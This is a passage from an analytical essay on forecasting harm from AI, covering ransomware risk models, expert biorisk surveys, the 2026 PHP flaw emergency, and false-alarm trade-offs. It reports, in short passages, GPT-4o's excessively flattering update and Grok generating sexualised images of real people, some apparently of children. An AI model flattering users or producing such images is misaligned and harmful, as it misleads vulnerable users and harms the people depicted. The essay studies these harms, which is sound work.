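The ranges are more informative than the central figures. For an AI with the capabilities of October 2025, the simulated experts' 90% range for the ransomware scenario ran from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year. The top is about 200 times the bottom, even though every estimator had been told what the AI could do.

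### Why a perfect test would barely narrow the range

An invented example shows why the range is so wide. Suppose that harm is the product of four factors, one of which is the AI's capability. Each factor has a tenfold 90% range, meaning that the top of the range is ten times the bottom. Suppose also that each is log-normal, so that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and that the errors are independent. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the widths of independent errors combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

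width of the product = √(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + *w*₃² + *w*₄²)

Each *w* is a factor's width in powers of ten, and here each is 1. The total width is √4 = 2 powers of ten, so the product has a 100-fold range. If a perfect evaluation removed all uncertainty about capability, the width would fall only to √3 (about 1.73), which is a 54-fold range. If the errors all went in the same direction, the widths would add up to 4, which is a 10,000-fold range.

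For a central estimate of $100 million a year, the three cases look like this:

| Case | 90% range | Top ÷ bottom | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four uncertain factors, independent errors | $10 million to $1 billion | 100 | about $270 million |
| Capability known exactly | $14 million to $730 million | 54 | about $210 million |
| Four uncertain factors, errors all the same way | $1 million to $10 billion | 10,000 | about $5 billion |

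The last column matters for any rule that limits expected harm. The central estimate is the same in every row, but the average rises with the uncertainty because a few very bad outcomes outweigh many mild ones. The human experts' ransomware estimates showed the same pattern, with an average above the middle half of the distribution.

In practice, estimates of the number of attackers and their chance of success may well both be too low or both too high, because the two can rise together. Both could also fall if defenders adopt AI faster than expected.

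The SaferAI simulation seems to assume the more favourable case, in which errors in the separate estimates are independent. At the October 2025 level, the simulated experts' ranges were about 16-fold for the number of gangs, 8-fold for attempts, 34-fold for the chance of success and 7-fold for recovery costs. Combining these as if they were independent gives a range of about 200-fold, almost exactly what the simulation produced. If the real errors tend to go in the same direction, the true range is wider.

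The same arithmetic suggests that better evidence about the chance of success would help most. Knowing that chance exactly would cut the overall range from 200-fold to about 50-fold, a bigger reduction than knowing any other single factor would bring. But a capability evaluation can't supply it, because the chance of success still had a 34-fold range after the AI's capability had been fixed. Uplift trials against realistic defences would come closer to measuring it.

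### Pricing events that have never happened

The ransomware model starts from an attack that criminals already carry out. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) deals with catastrophes that have no record. It argues that the main difficulty is the lack of a list of possible events, which analysts need before they can estimate probabilities. Analysts also tend to infer future risks only from past ones, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem.

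Medicine offers a contrast to AI. A regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is, how to detect it and what it costs. Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems needed to count such harms.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed stories of possible catastrophes, insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers combine the results. The teams then repeat the process. US terrorism insurance provides a precedent. In 2024, a government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb in Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction.

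Under the proposal, the writers and the underwriters would work independently. This seems wise, because extra detail makes a story less likely but can make it feel more likely, and the story's writer is probably the worst placed to notice.

To combine the estimates, they start with a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process:

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ, where *n* = *N*(*t*)

*N*(*t*) is the number of events up to time *t*, each *Z* is the loss from one event, and *X*(*t*) is the total loss from those events. In the simplest version, events happen at a constant average rate, and each loss does not depend on how many events there are. The expected loss per year is then the yearly rate multiplied by the average loss per event.

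Estimating frequency and size separately distinguishes harms that have the same expected cost. Suppose that AI-assisted frauds happen 200 times a year and cost $1 million each, while an AI-enabled disaster happens once in 50 years on average and costs $10 billion. Both have an expected cost of $200 million a year. A government can budget for the frauds because they cost about the same every year. The disaster costs nothing in 98% of years, but when it happens it costs 50 times the annual average.

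The simple version fits AI poorly because the rate of attacks may jump when someone publishes a capable open-weight model, and one flaw in a widely used model could cause many losses together. Carpenter and colleagues call this version simplistic and go on to a more general model. But no statistical model can supply the rate of an event that has never happened. The underwriters would still have to use their judgement, and the total would leave out any catastrophe that the writers failed to imagine.

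Carpenter and colleagues reply that repeating the process would lead people to imagine more and more of the events they had previously missed. They also expect it to restrain excessive alarm, because someone who had to price an implausible scenario would give it a low probability. They support these claims with a mathematical model, so it remains to be seen whether real underwriters would behave this way.

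### What experts expect of an AI-enabled epidemic

Another approach is to ask people directly for the probability of the final harm, without estimating the steps in between. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they were asked to assume that AI matched the best of several expert teams on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

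Both figures cover all human-caused epidemics, including those in which AI plays no part, and they do not show that AI makes an epidemic five times as likely. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, explains in its summary, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, that the experts had to assume AI achieved the result in the first quarter of 2026. Most of them thought this would not happen until after 2030. An expert who imagined such early success may also have imagined an AI that was better at many other things, so the increase does not measure the effect of one test score.

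AI had met the condition by April 2025, when the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 could match the top team. The experts' answers therefore seemed to imply a risk of about 1.5%.

A later survey, reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, casts doubt on that. In the second half of 2025, they asked 77 forecasters about almost the same event, defined as an outbreak causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, including accidental releases. The median forecast was again 0.3%. The two surveys used different panels, so this result doesn't prove that any forecaster was inconsistent. But the fivefold increase had not appeared in the forecasts after AI passed the test, which is a reason to be wary of conditional forecasts of this kind.

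The median also doesn't show how much the forecasters disagreed. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200.

The forecasters did respond to evidence. Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of them again after Active Site's laboratory trial had found no significant benefit to novices from AI. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters' answers also became much closer together, but this doesn't show that they became more accurate. They had seen one another's estimates as well as the trial's result.

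The researchers also asked the forecasters about a hypothetical future trial in which 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% without it. Their median risk estimate was 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in laboratory success only roughly doubled the estimated risk, presumably because they thought other obstacles would remain.

The 2025 expert survey also covered safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, which is a different condition from the virology test. The estimate fell to 0.4% if the most advanced models were also required to have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and the major economies required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Open-weight models are only months behind the most advanced ones, so a rule that kept only the most advanced models closed might not protect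 anyone for long.

### What tsunami modellers have and AI modellers lack

The ransomware model has to use the judgement of nine people or of a language model in place of equations like those that connect the earthquake to the wave in a tsunami forecast.

Tsunami centres can also draw on millions of precomputed scenarios that stay valid for years. SaferAI has nine scenarios, and they go out of date quickly, so a library of AI scenarios would need constant revision. For example, Murray and colleagues note that the Cl0p gang, once known for both stealing and encrypting files, now increasingly just steals them. In one survey, the average cost of recovering from ransomware fell by almost half between 2024 and 2025.

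The third advantage of tsunami forecasting is a record of past events. Large tsunamis are rare, but each one produces measurements at many places, and modellers can check their forecasts against all of them. Ransomware attacks are common, but many victims don't disclose them, and the public records rarely show how likely each step was to succeed. There are no past cases of an AI-enabled epidemic. The comparison with tsunamis is therefore much less discouraging for cybercrime than for biological weapons.

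Murray and colleagues answer that rough numbers are still useful if they are explicit, because experts can then find where they disagree. Someone who thinks a gang makes 400 attempts a year instead of 200 can change that input and see the baseline harm double. A developer that relies on a capability threshold also has to judge whether its safeguards are sufficient, but outsiders can't see the numbers behind that judgement. The nuclear power and aviation industries took decades to develop their quantitative methods.

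This is a good argument for building the models and using them to compare defences. For example, the simulated experts repeatedly named separated networks and offline backups as barriers that a more capable AI would not remove. That advice holds even if the dollar figures are wrong. The argument is weaker for showing that an AI model is safe enough to release. With a 200-fold range, a developer could pick a figure near the bottom and still claim to have followed the method. Publishing the whole range and every input would make that harder.

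Few developers had committed to anything so explicit when SaferAI rated 12 of their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports a median overall score of 18%, with scores ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The median was 16% for risk identification, which includes risk modelling, and 17% for risk analysis and evaluation. A developer that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would still have scored only 39% for analysis and evaluation, the lowest such score of the four areas rated. This suggests that the methods themselves are immature.

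SaferAI is not a neutral judge, since it promotes quantitative modelling and based its criteria on a proposal it helped develop. The ratings also cover written commitments, and a developer may do more than it promises. Ziosi and many colleagues, one of them from SaferAI, likewise find that the use of established risk-management methods for the most advanced AI remains limited.

Two of the weakest areas are directly relevant to the models described here. Most developers scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, a gap that *Dark Speculation* is meant to fill. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, so even a developer with a good estimate of the harm would have had no clear limit to compare it with.

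## How past forecasts of AI harm turned out

Scoring a forecast of harm requires knowing what harm the forecaster expected, by what date, and how to measure it. Few public warnings about AI include all three. Many are also conditional. For example, a developer may warn that criminals could misuse a model if they got it, then keep it from them, so nobody learns what would have happened.

### GPT-2 and the 2024 elections

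In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fluent English. The announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, warned that people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam and phishing, but gave no dates or numbers. OpenAI released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

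The staged release can explain only part of why OpenAI found little misuse. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full-size model. For more than two months, anyone could download a model much like the one OpenAI was withholding, and OpenAI still found little misuse. GPT-2 itself was probably not very dangerous. But OpenAI had warned about the right kinds of harm, since criminals did later use better models to improve fraudulent emails.

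The forecasts about elections were more alarming. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, based on a survey of almost 1,500 experts. It linked that risk to AI and to the many elections due in that period. AI was clearly capable of producing disinformation by then. That same month, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary.

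Later studies found far less deception than the experts had feared. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found only 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections of 2024. They found no conclusive evidence that AI had changed the result of the US election. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) reviewed a database of AI use in elections and judged that half the cases involved no intent to deceive. In the deceptive cases, they argued, someone could have made similar content cheaply without AI.

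Social media companies had prepared for the elections, so the warnings may have prevented some deception, but Kapoor and Narayanan's second finding counts against that as the main explanation. If ordinary editing software would have served nearly as well, forecasters had overestimated how much AI would help deceivers. Simon, Altay and Mercier had argued similarly before the elections, in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), that the influence of false stories depends more on people's appetite for them than on their number. AI may still have had effects that are hard to measure, such as leading voters to doubt genuine recordings.

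### Claude Mythos Preview and the flaws of 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to large technology companies and about 40 other organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

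Anthropic also forecast that other developers would have similar models before long, and said the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. It thought defenders would gain more than attackers in the long run, after a transition that might be turbulent. It gave no dates or quantities with these forecasts.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told the newsletter *Platformer* that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months, and that every ransomware gang would then be able to find and use new flaws. The six months ended in October.

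Stamos was right about the capability. The open-weight GLM-5.3, which Lambert judged as capable as Mythos Preview, came out roughly five months after the announcement. There is less evidence of the predicted harm. AI-assisted attacks have risen since September, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses.

The clearest change in 2026 was the rise in known security flaws. In February, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, forecast about 59,000 for the year, with a 90% range of roughly 30,000 to 118,000. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that the count had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. At that average pace, the year would end at about 114,000, just below the top of FIRST's range. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of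 the increase to AI.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. That sounds reassuring, but the number of exploited flaws depends on the total as well:

exploited flaws = recorded flaws × share exploited

The 2025 total was below 50,000 flaws, and 1.4% of 50,000 is 700. The same share of 100,000 is 1,400. The share stayed stable while the total doubled, so about twice as many flaws were exploited, with six weeks of the year still to go.

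A steady share is also a little surprising. It should have fallen to 0.7% when the total doubled if attackers could handle only about 700 flaws a year, and risen sharply if AI had let them exploit almost anything. The number of flaws attackers exploited evidently grew about as fast as the number discovered.

These figures do not measure harm directly. One exploited flaw may affect a single company or a million, and researchers can count only the exploitation that somebody notices. Attackers have also had little time to exploit flaws recorded in November, so the 2026 figure may still rise.

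Project Glasswing depended on defenders repairing flaws as well as finding them, and repairs have been slow. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, which puts the fixed share at about 4%. Some maintainers may have repaired flaws without anyone updating the ledger. Even so, the early access gave defenders much less protection than the number of flaws found suggests.

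GPT-5.5 is about as capable as Mythos Preview and caused no catastrophe, but it had safeguards and OpenAI could block its users. It is therefore limited evidence of whether restricting Mythos Preview prevented a disaster. GLM-5.3 is a better comparison because anyone can remove its safeguards. It caused no disaster in its first month, which suggests, as Lambert concluded, that a leak of Mythos Preview in April would not have caused immediate disaster. That month is weaker evidence about a leak's effects over a year, or about the effects in April itself, when defenders had had no time to prepare.

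### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes two flaws in PHP that could let a stranger take control of a web server.

A PHP developer found the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024, while fixing a problem that an outside audit had identified. The security team suspected that someone might be able to exploit the flaw but found no way to do so. Each possible repair risked breaking other software, the team could not agree on one, and work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

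AI-assisted research then made the danger clear. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026, as part of an OpenAI programme that looks for flaws in widely used free software. On 11 August, Calif reported that an attacker could use the 2024 flaw to take over a server. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security firm Wiz did so on 24 August. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Calif found the flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that never beat the hardest simulated network used by the UK's AI Security Institute. The PHP Foundation had scanned the language with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but says it did not fully understand the danger until the August reports.

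The foundation made repairing the flaws its top security priority, but the work still took 71 days, which helps explain the slow progress on the Glasswing list. Since July, the PHP team had also worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, and a person makes the final decision on each one.

Everyone involved had agreed to keep the details secret until the fix came out on 21 October, but Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, reports that an anonymous user posted some information on a technology forum on 20 October. That night the software company Chainguard shipped repaired versions to its customers hours early. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that those reports did not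 hold up.

Evidence from Amazon, which runs decoy servers to observe attackers, partly supports Lorenc. Amazon says that someone tried to exploit the flaws on one of these servers on 17 October, and that several more attempts began about 12 hours before the planned release. It could not tell how the first attacker had learned of the flaws, or whether the later attempts would have worked on real systems. But attackers can also use an early fix to find the flaws, so the reports of attacks alone do not show that Chainguard's choice was safer.

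Website owners had to act before they could install the official fix. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, several French public bodies and the University of Vienna took sites offline. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) reports that dozens of government agencies issued urgent warnings. Banks in Japan also went offline. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Internet Archive closed briefly and used Claude to help repair its older versions of PHP.

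A public warning about a software flaw can increase the number of people trying to exploit it, and this announcement did attract attackers. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaw in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by the next day.

Early reports often did not distinguish attempted attacks from successful ones. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) reported on 21 October that attackers were already exploiting the flaws. A day later, German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that no attempt had yet worked, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Firmer counts came the following week from SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*,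 GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) and *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026).

| Source | Date | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC Media UK, on a research laboratory in Delft | 26 October | More than 50,000 | None reported |
| SC Media UK, on a researcher at Perplexity | 26 October | No count | 35, on decoys set up to be easy to attack |
| GreyNoise, a firm that tracks internet attacks | 28 October | 209,276 | 2, both on decoys and from one attacker |
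| Corvin | 28 October | No count | 24 firewalls, and a network linked to the US government |

By 30 October, a wave of mass website hacks had been largely averted, according to Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (2026). But the official fix covers only recent versions of PHP, and Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reported two weeks after the release that nearly 30 million servers still lacked the update.

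### A warning that worked, or a forecast that was wrong

In December, Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the episode had been a real emergency or mass hysteria. Mowshowitz had already compared it to the year 2000 computer bug, which might have caused serious damage if programmers had not spent years repairing old software. In both cases, the limited damage could mean either that the response prevented the harm or that there was never much harm to prevent.

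The difficulty is that a warning usually describes what will happen if nobody acts, and then people act. Only the harm that remains after their response is visible. To estimate what the response achieved, one needs a group that did not respond. For PHP, a simple estimate would be:

takeovers prevented = (*r*ᵤ − *r*ₚ) × *N*

Here *r*ᵤ is the share of unpatched servers that attackers take over, *r*ₚ is the share of patched servers they take over, and *N* is the number of patched servers. Two invented cases, each with 10 million patched servers, show why the unpatched ones matter:

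| | Unpatched servers taken over | Patched servers taken over | Takeovers prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning worked | 2% | 0.01% | 199,000 |
| The forecast was too high | 0.02% | 0.01% | 1,000 |

In both cases, attackers compromise 1,000 of the patched servers. Someone who looked only at those servers couldn't tell whether the warning had prevented a disaster or very little.

PHP is unusually good for this comparison because so many servers stayed unpatched. If attackers had taken over 2% of Kaspersky's figure of 30 million servers, there would have been 600,000 victims. By 28 October, only dozens of successful attacks had been confirmed, more than half of them on decoys. GreyNoise saw only two successes in a week, which patching cannot explain because it had left some of its decoys vulnerable on purpose. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, also found the flaws harder to exploit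 than expected. Sanabria attributed the limited damage to luck because the flaws were hard to exploit, but hoped the publicity had helped security staff get urgent repairs approved.

For the first week or two, then, the difficulty of the attack probably protected more websites than the patches did, and fears of immediate mass hacking were too high. Patching was still worthwhile. The security firm Trail of Bits says it has an unpublished attack that works reliably on standard server configurations, and the patches will matter a great deal if criminals develop something similar. They may do so soon. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes Google's November report that an AI system had built attacks from published fixes without human help.

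The comparison has weaknesses. Cloudflare's filters also protected some unpatched servers, which would make patching look less useful than it was. Servers that nobody updates may also be old machines that attackers don't want, or may have owners who wouldn't notice a break-in. Better evidence would come from inspecting a random sample of patched and unpatched servers for signs of intrusion, then inspecting them again a few months later. The case for the warning would be strong if a reliable attack had spread by then and far more of the unpatched servers had been broken into, but weak if the two groups had similar rates of intrusion.

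The timing of an attack can also help. According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, OpenAI says AI found the flaws before attackers did. The attempt Amazon recorded came 67 days after Calif's report, which fits that claim. It also means at least one outsider may have had the information while almost every website was unprotected. Attacks from that period are valuable evidence because no public response had yet changed the outcome.

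Forecasters could make their forecasts easier to judge later by estimating the harm both with and without a response, as Reichstein and colleagues propose for floods. In October 2026, the public statements mostly described how serious the flaws were. OpenAI called them "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory", and the PHP team gave each a severity score of 9.2 out of 10. Neither predicted how many websites attackers would take over, so the outcome cannot prove either wrong.

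The response itself caused harm, as the Kamchatka evacuations had. Hundreds of websites went offline, and technicians worked through the night. A full assessment would weigh that harm against the break-ins prevented, but nobody seems to have published one for PHP.

### Harms that no threshold covered

While experts worried about AI deceiving voters, the same technology was already hurting other people. In *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornography made without consent, and that this pornography targeted women. These figures were available more than four years before the 2024 election forecasts.

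The problem grew as image tools became easier to use. Users discovered that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs. In January 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, studied a sample of Grok's images and estimated that the chatbot had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate depends on how the group classified its sample, but the total would be very large even if the estimate were much too high.

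No capability threshold gave warning of this, because the thresholds in developers' safety frameworks mostly concern catastrophes such as engineered pandemics and major cyberattacks, and photo editing does not look dangerous by that standard. In the expected-harm formula from the first section, the loss from each image is small compared with that from a pandemic, but very many people are willing to cause it and almost every attempt succeeds. Thresholds based only on extreme losses will therefore miss harms of this kind.

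Anyone could also have easily tested for it by asking the model to undress someone in a photograph and seeing whether it refused. Tsunami forecasters had not prepared for a source like the Tonga eruption, whereas sexual deepfakes were well known, and the companies that failed to prevent them had not given them enough priority.

Chatbots that flatter their users are closer to a real surprise. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model excessively agreeable, even towards harmful ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the results of its standard tests and a trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery.

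In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so this was about 1.2 million people. The figure measures how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT. Many of them would have been in distress without it, and the harm ChatGPT causes could be far smaller. A capability evaluation would have missed the danger, which depended more on how the model talked to users and on their state of mind than on any advanced skill.

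### Capability forecasts mostly came out too low

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are easier to score than forecasts of harm, because they can be checked against benchmark results on a set date. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of capability forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records on other subjects) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

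One of Todd's forecasts was far too low, even though he had been more optimistic than most. He predicted that models would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

Forecasters did better over a single year. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss mentioned was on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that SaferAI's experts later used in their ransomware model. Forecasters expected a score of 62%, but the best model scored 82%.

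People underestimated AI's hacking ability and then overestimated the immediate damage from a major software flaw. These errors are compatible because harm depends on other factors besides capability. Someone who raises their estimate of a capability after a surprising test result can easily raise their estimate of the harm too, without checking whether those other factors have changed.

Forecasts in laboratory biology also erred in both directions. AI matched top virologists on a test years earlier than most experts expected, but it helped the novices in Active Site's trial far less than other experts had predicted. Underestimated benchmark results are therefore a poor reason to raise every forecast of harm by the same proportion.

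### Five ways to be wrong

The errors in these cases fall into five kinds, and one forecast can contain several of them.

| Kind of error | Example | What people expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 2024 elections | AI would deceive voters on a large scale | Few fakes went viral, and researchers could not show that any changed a result |
| Timing | GPT-2 | Misuse might follow the model's release in 2019 | OpenAI found little misuse that year, and criminals adopted later models |
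| Type of harm | Hacking after Mythos Preview | Ransomware gangs would use newly found flaws | Attacks increased, but attackers kept exploiting familiar weaknesses |
| People affected | Deepfakes | Voters and politicians would be the main victims | Women and girls were the main victims |
| Response | Project Glasswing | Early access would let defenders repair software in time | Maintainers received thousands of reports and fixed a small share |

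Arguments about whether a warning was hype focus mostly on the size of the harm. Other errors, such as misjudging who will be harmed, can matter more to someone preparing for it. A government that expected deepfakes to target politicians would have spent its money on checking campaign videos. Even if it had estimated the total number of deepfakes perfectly, that spending would not have helped a schoolgirl whose classmates had turned her photograph into a fake nude.

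Forecasters can overestimate or underestimate how well people will respond to a threat. Project Glasswing overestimated how much already overworked maintainers could do. During the PHP emergency, website owners and companies such as Cloudflare acted within hours, faster than anyone could reasonably have counted on. Both cases involved repairing software, yet a forecaster who had studied one closely could still have been wrong about the other.

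In three of the cases, GPT-2, the 2024 elections and the PHP flaws, the harm was smaller than feared, at least in the short term. Three cases are very weak evidence of a general tendency to overestimate harm. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, three independent cases would all be overestimates one time in eight. These cases were not independent either, because each involved the same companies, the same news media and many of the same commentators.

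Selection bias is a bigger problem, because someone who looks up famous warnings will find the ones that came true and the ones that were exaggerated, but will miss harms that arrived without a warning. Sexual deepfakes show that such harms can be large. A fair record would start from a complete set of forecasts, including the dull ones and those predicting that little would happen, and check each on its due date. Todd could do something close to this for capabilities because forecasters had answered the same numerical questions.

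The deadlines for the most serious forecasts about hacking have also not yet passed. Mowshowitz describes a small conference in October 2026 at which many participants predicted that AI would make the internet "a severely hostile place" within six to twelve months. That puts the deadline between April and October 2027. Unless someone decides beforehand how many break-ins or outages would count as severely hostile, both those who made the forecast and those who doubted it will be able to say they were right.

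## Choosing when to warn when false and missed alarms both cost

Officials must decide how much evidence justifies a warning before they know which forecasts will come true. A *false alarm* is a warning followed by less harm than the warning level implied. A *missed alarm* is harm greater than the warning level implied, or harm with no warning. With the same evidence available, officials who warn more readily will have fewer missed alarms but more false alarms.

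### Why fewer false alarms mean more missed ones

Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, explain the trade-off between false and missed alarms with signal detection theory, which separates the quality of the evidence from how much of it a forecaster requires before warning. In this theory, each storm or earthquake has a score for how strongly the evidence points to harm. Harmful events tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. The forecaster picks a threshold score and warns whenever an event exceeds it.

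Suppose that scores average 0 for harmless events and 2 for harmful ones, and that the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Score needed for a warning | Harmless events that get a warning | Harmful events that get none |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 2% | 50% |

No warning threshold makes both errors rare, but better instruments can do so by moving the two curves further apart. If harmful events had an average score of 3 instead of 2, a forecaster who required a score of at least 1.5 before warning would make each error only about 7% of the time.

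US tornado forecasters have improved their evidence and have also changed how much of it they require before warning. In 1986 they warned of about a quarter of tornadoes before they touched down. By the early 2000s they warned of about two-thirds, partly because of new radars. After the deadly tornadoes of 2011, critics called for fewer false alarms. False alarms decreased from 2012, but the share of tornadoes with advance warning fell to about half. Brooks and Correia found no change in the forecasters' skill, so the forecasters had apparently begun to require more evidence. At the error rates of the time, reducing the share of warnings that were false by one percentage point also reduced the share of tornadoes detected by about two points. Most of the extra misses were weak tornadoes, which makes the change less worrying. But Brooks and Correia knew of no estimate of how much harm each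 kind of error does, so nobody could say whether the change had done more good than harm.

### Thirteen earthquakes in the Mediterranean

Selva and colleagues measured the same trade-off for tsunamis, using the 13 Mediterranean earthquakes on which they tested their probabilistic forecast. The region's warning system has three alert levels, which they matched to waves below 10 centimetres, from 10 to 50 centimetres, and above 50 centimetres. At each place with an observation, they compared the alert level a method would have assigned with the level matching the observed waves.

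A probabilistic forecast gives a range of possible wave heights, so someone has to choose which height sets the alert. The wave has an even chance of exceeding the median but only a 1% chance of exceeding the 99th percentile, so basing the alert on the 99th percentile is far more cautious.

| Method | Missed alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matrix (a table based on magnitude, location and distance) | about 3% | about 55% |
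| Envelope (the highest wave among several plausible scenarios) | about 3% | about 55% |
| Single best-matching scenario | 11% | about 3% |
| Probabilistic forecast, median | 14% | under 1% |
| Probabilistic forecast, 99th percentile | under 1% | 53% |

Moving from the median to the 99th percentile nearly eliminated missed alarms, but more than half of the alert levels were then too high. The two cautious standard methods are close to the 99th percentile, and the best-matching scenario is close to the median. Warning centres that use the standard methods have therefore already chosen a balance between missed alarms and excessive alert levels, even if they never discussed it.

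Using the 99th percentile led to fewer missed alarms than using the decision matrix, with about the same rate of false alarms. This suggests the matrix leaves some of the available evidence unused, but with only 13 earthquakes, the difference could be due to chance.

### The cost-loss rule

The best balance between false and missed alarms depends on how bad each error is. Let *C* be the cost of acting on a warning, *L* the loss that acting would prevent if the harm occurred, and *p* the probability of the harm.

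| | Harmful wave | No harmful wave |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | *C* | *C* |
| Don't warn | *L* | 0 |

(Damage that no warning could prevent is the same in both rows, so it doesn't affect the choice.) Warning costs *C* whatever happens. Not warning costs *L* with probability *p*, which is *p* × *L* on average. Warning is therefore the cheaper choice when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, which gives the rule

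warn when *p* > *C* / *L*

In 1986 Hawaii evacuated its coasts for a tsunami that turned out to be small. A state study put the cost at about $40 million, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. If evacuating before a destructive wave would prevent a loss of $4 billion, including the value placed on lives, the threshold for evacuating is a 1% chance of such a wave ($40 million ÷ $4 billion).

Suppose 100 earthquakes each have a 1% chance of sending a destructive wave to Hawaii. Evacuating for all of them costs 100 × $40 million, or $4 billion. Never evacuating also costs $4 billion on average, because one destructive wave is expected. The two policies break even at 1%, and evacuation is better at any higher probability. A warning centre would therefore be justified in warning at 1%, even though 99 in 100 of those warnings would be false alarms. Its overall false-alarm rate would be lower,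 because some of its warnings would follow earthquakes with a much higher chance of a destructive wave.

### Hawaii's false alarms

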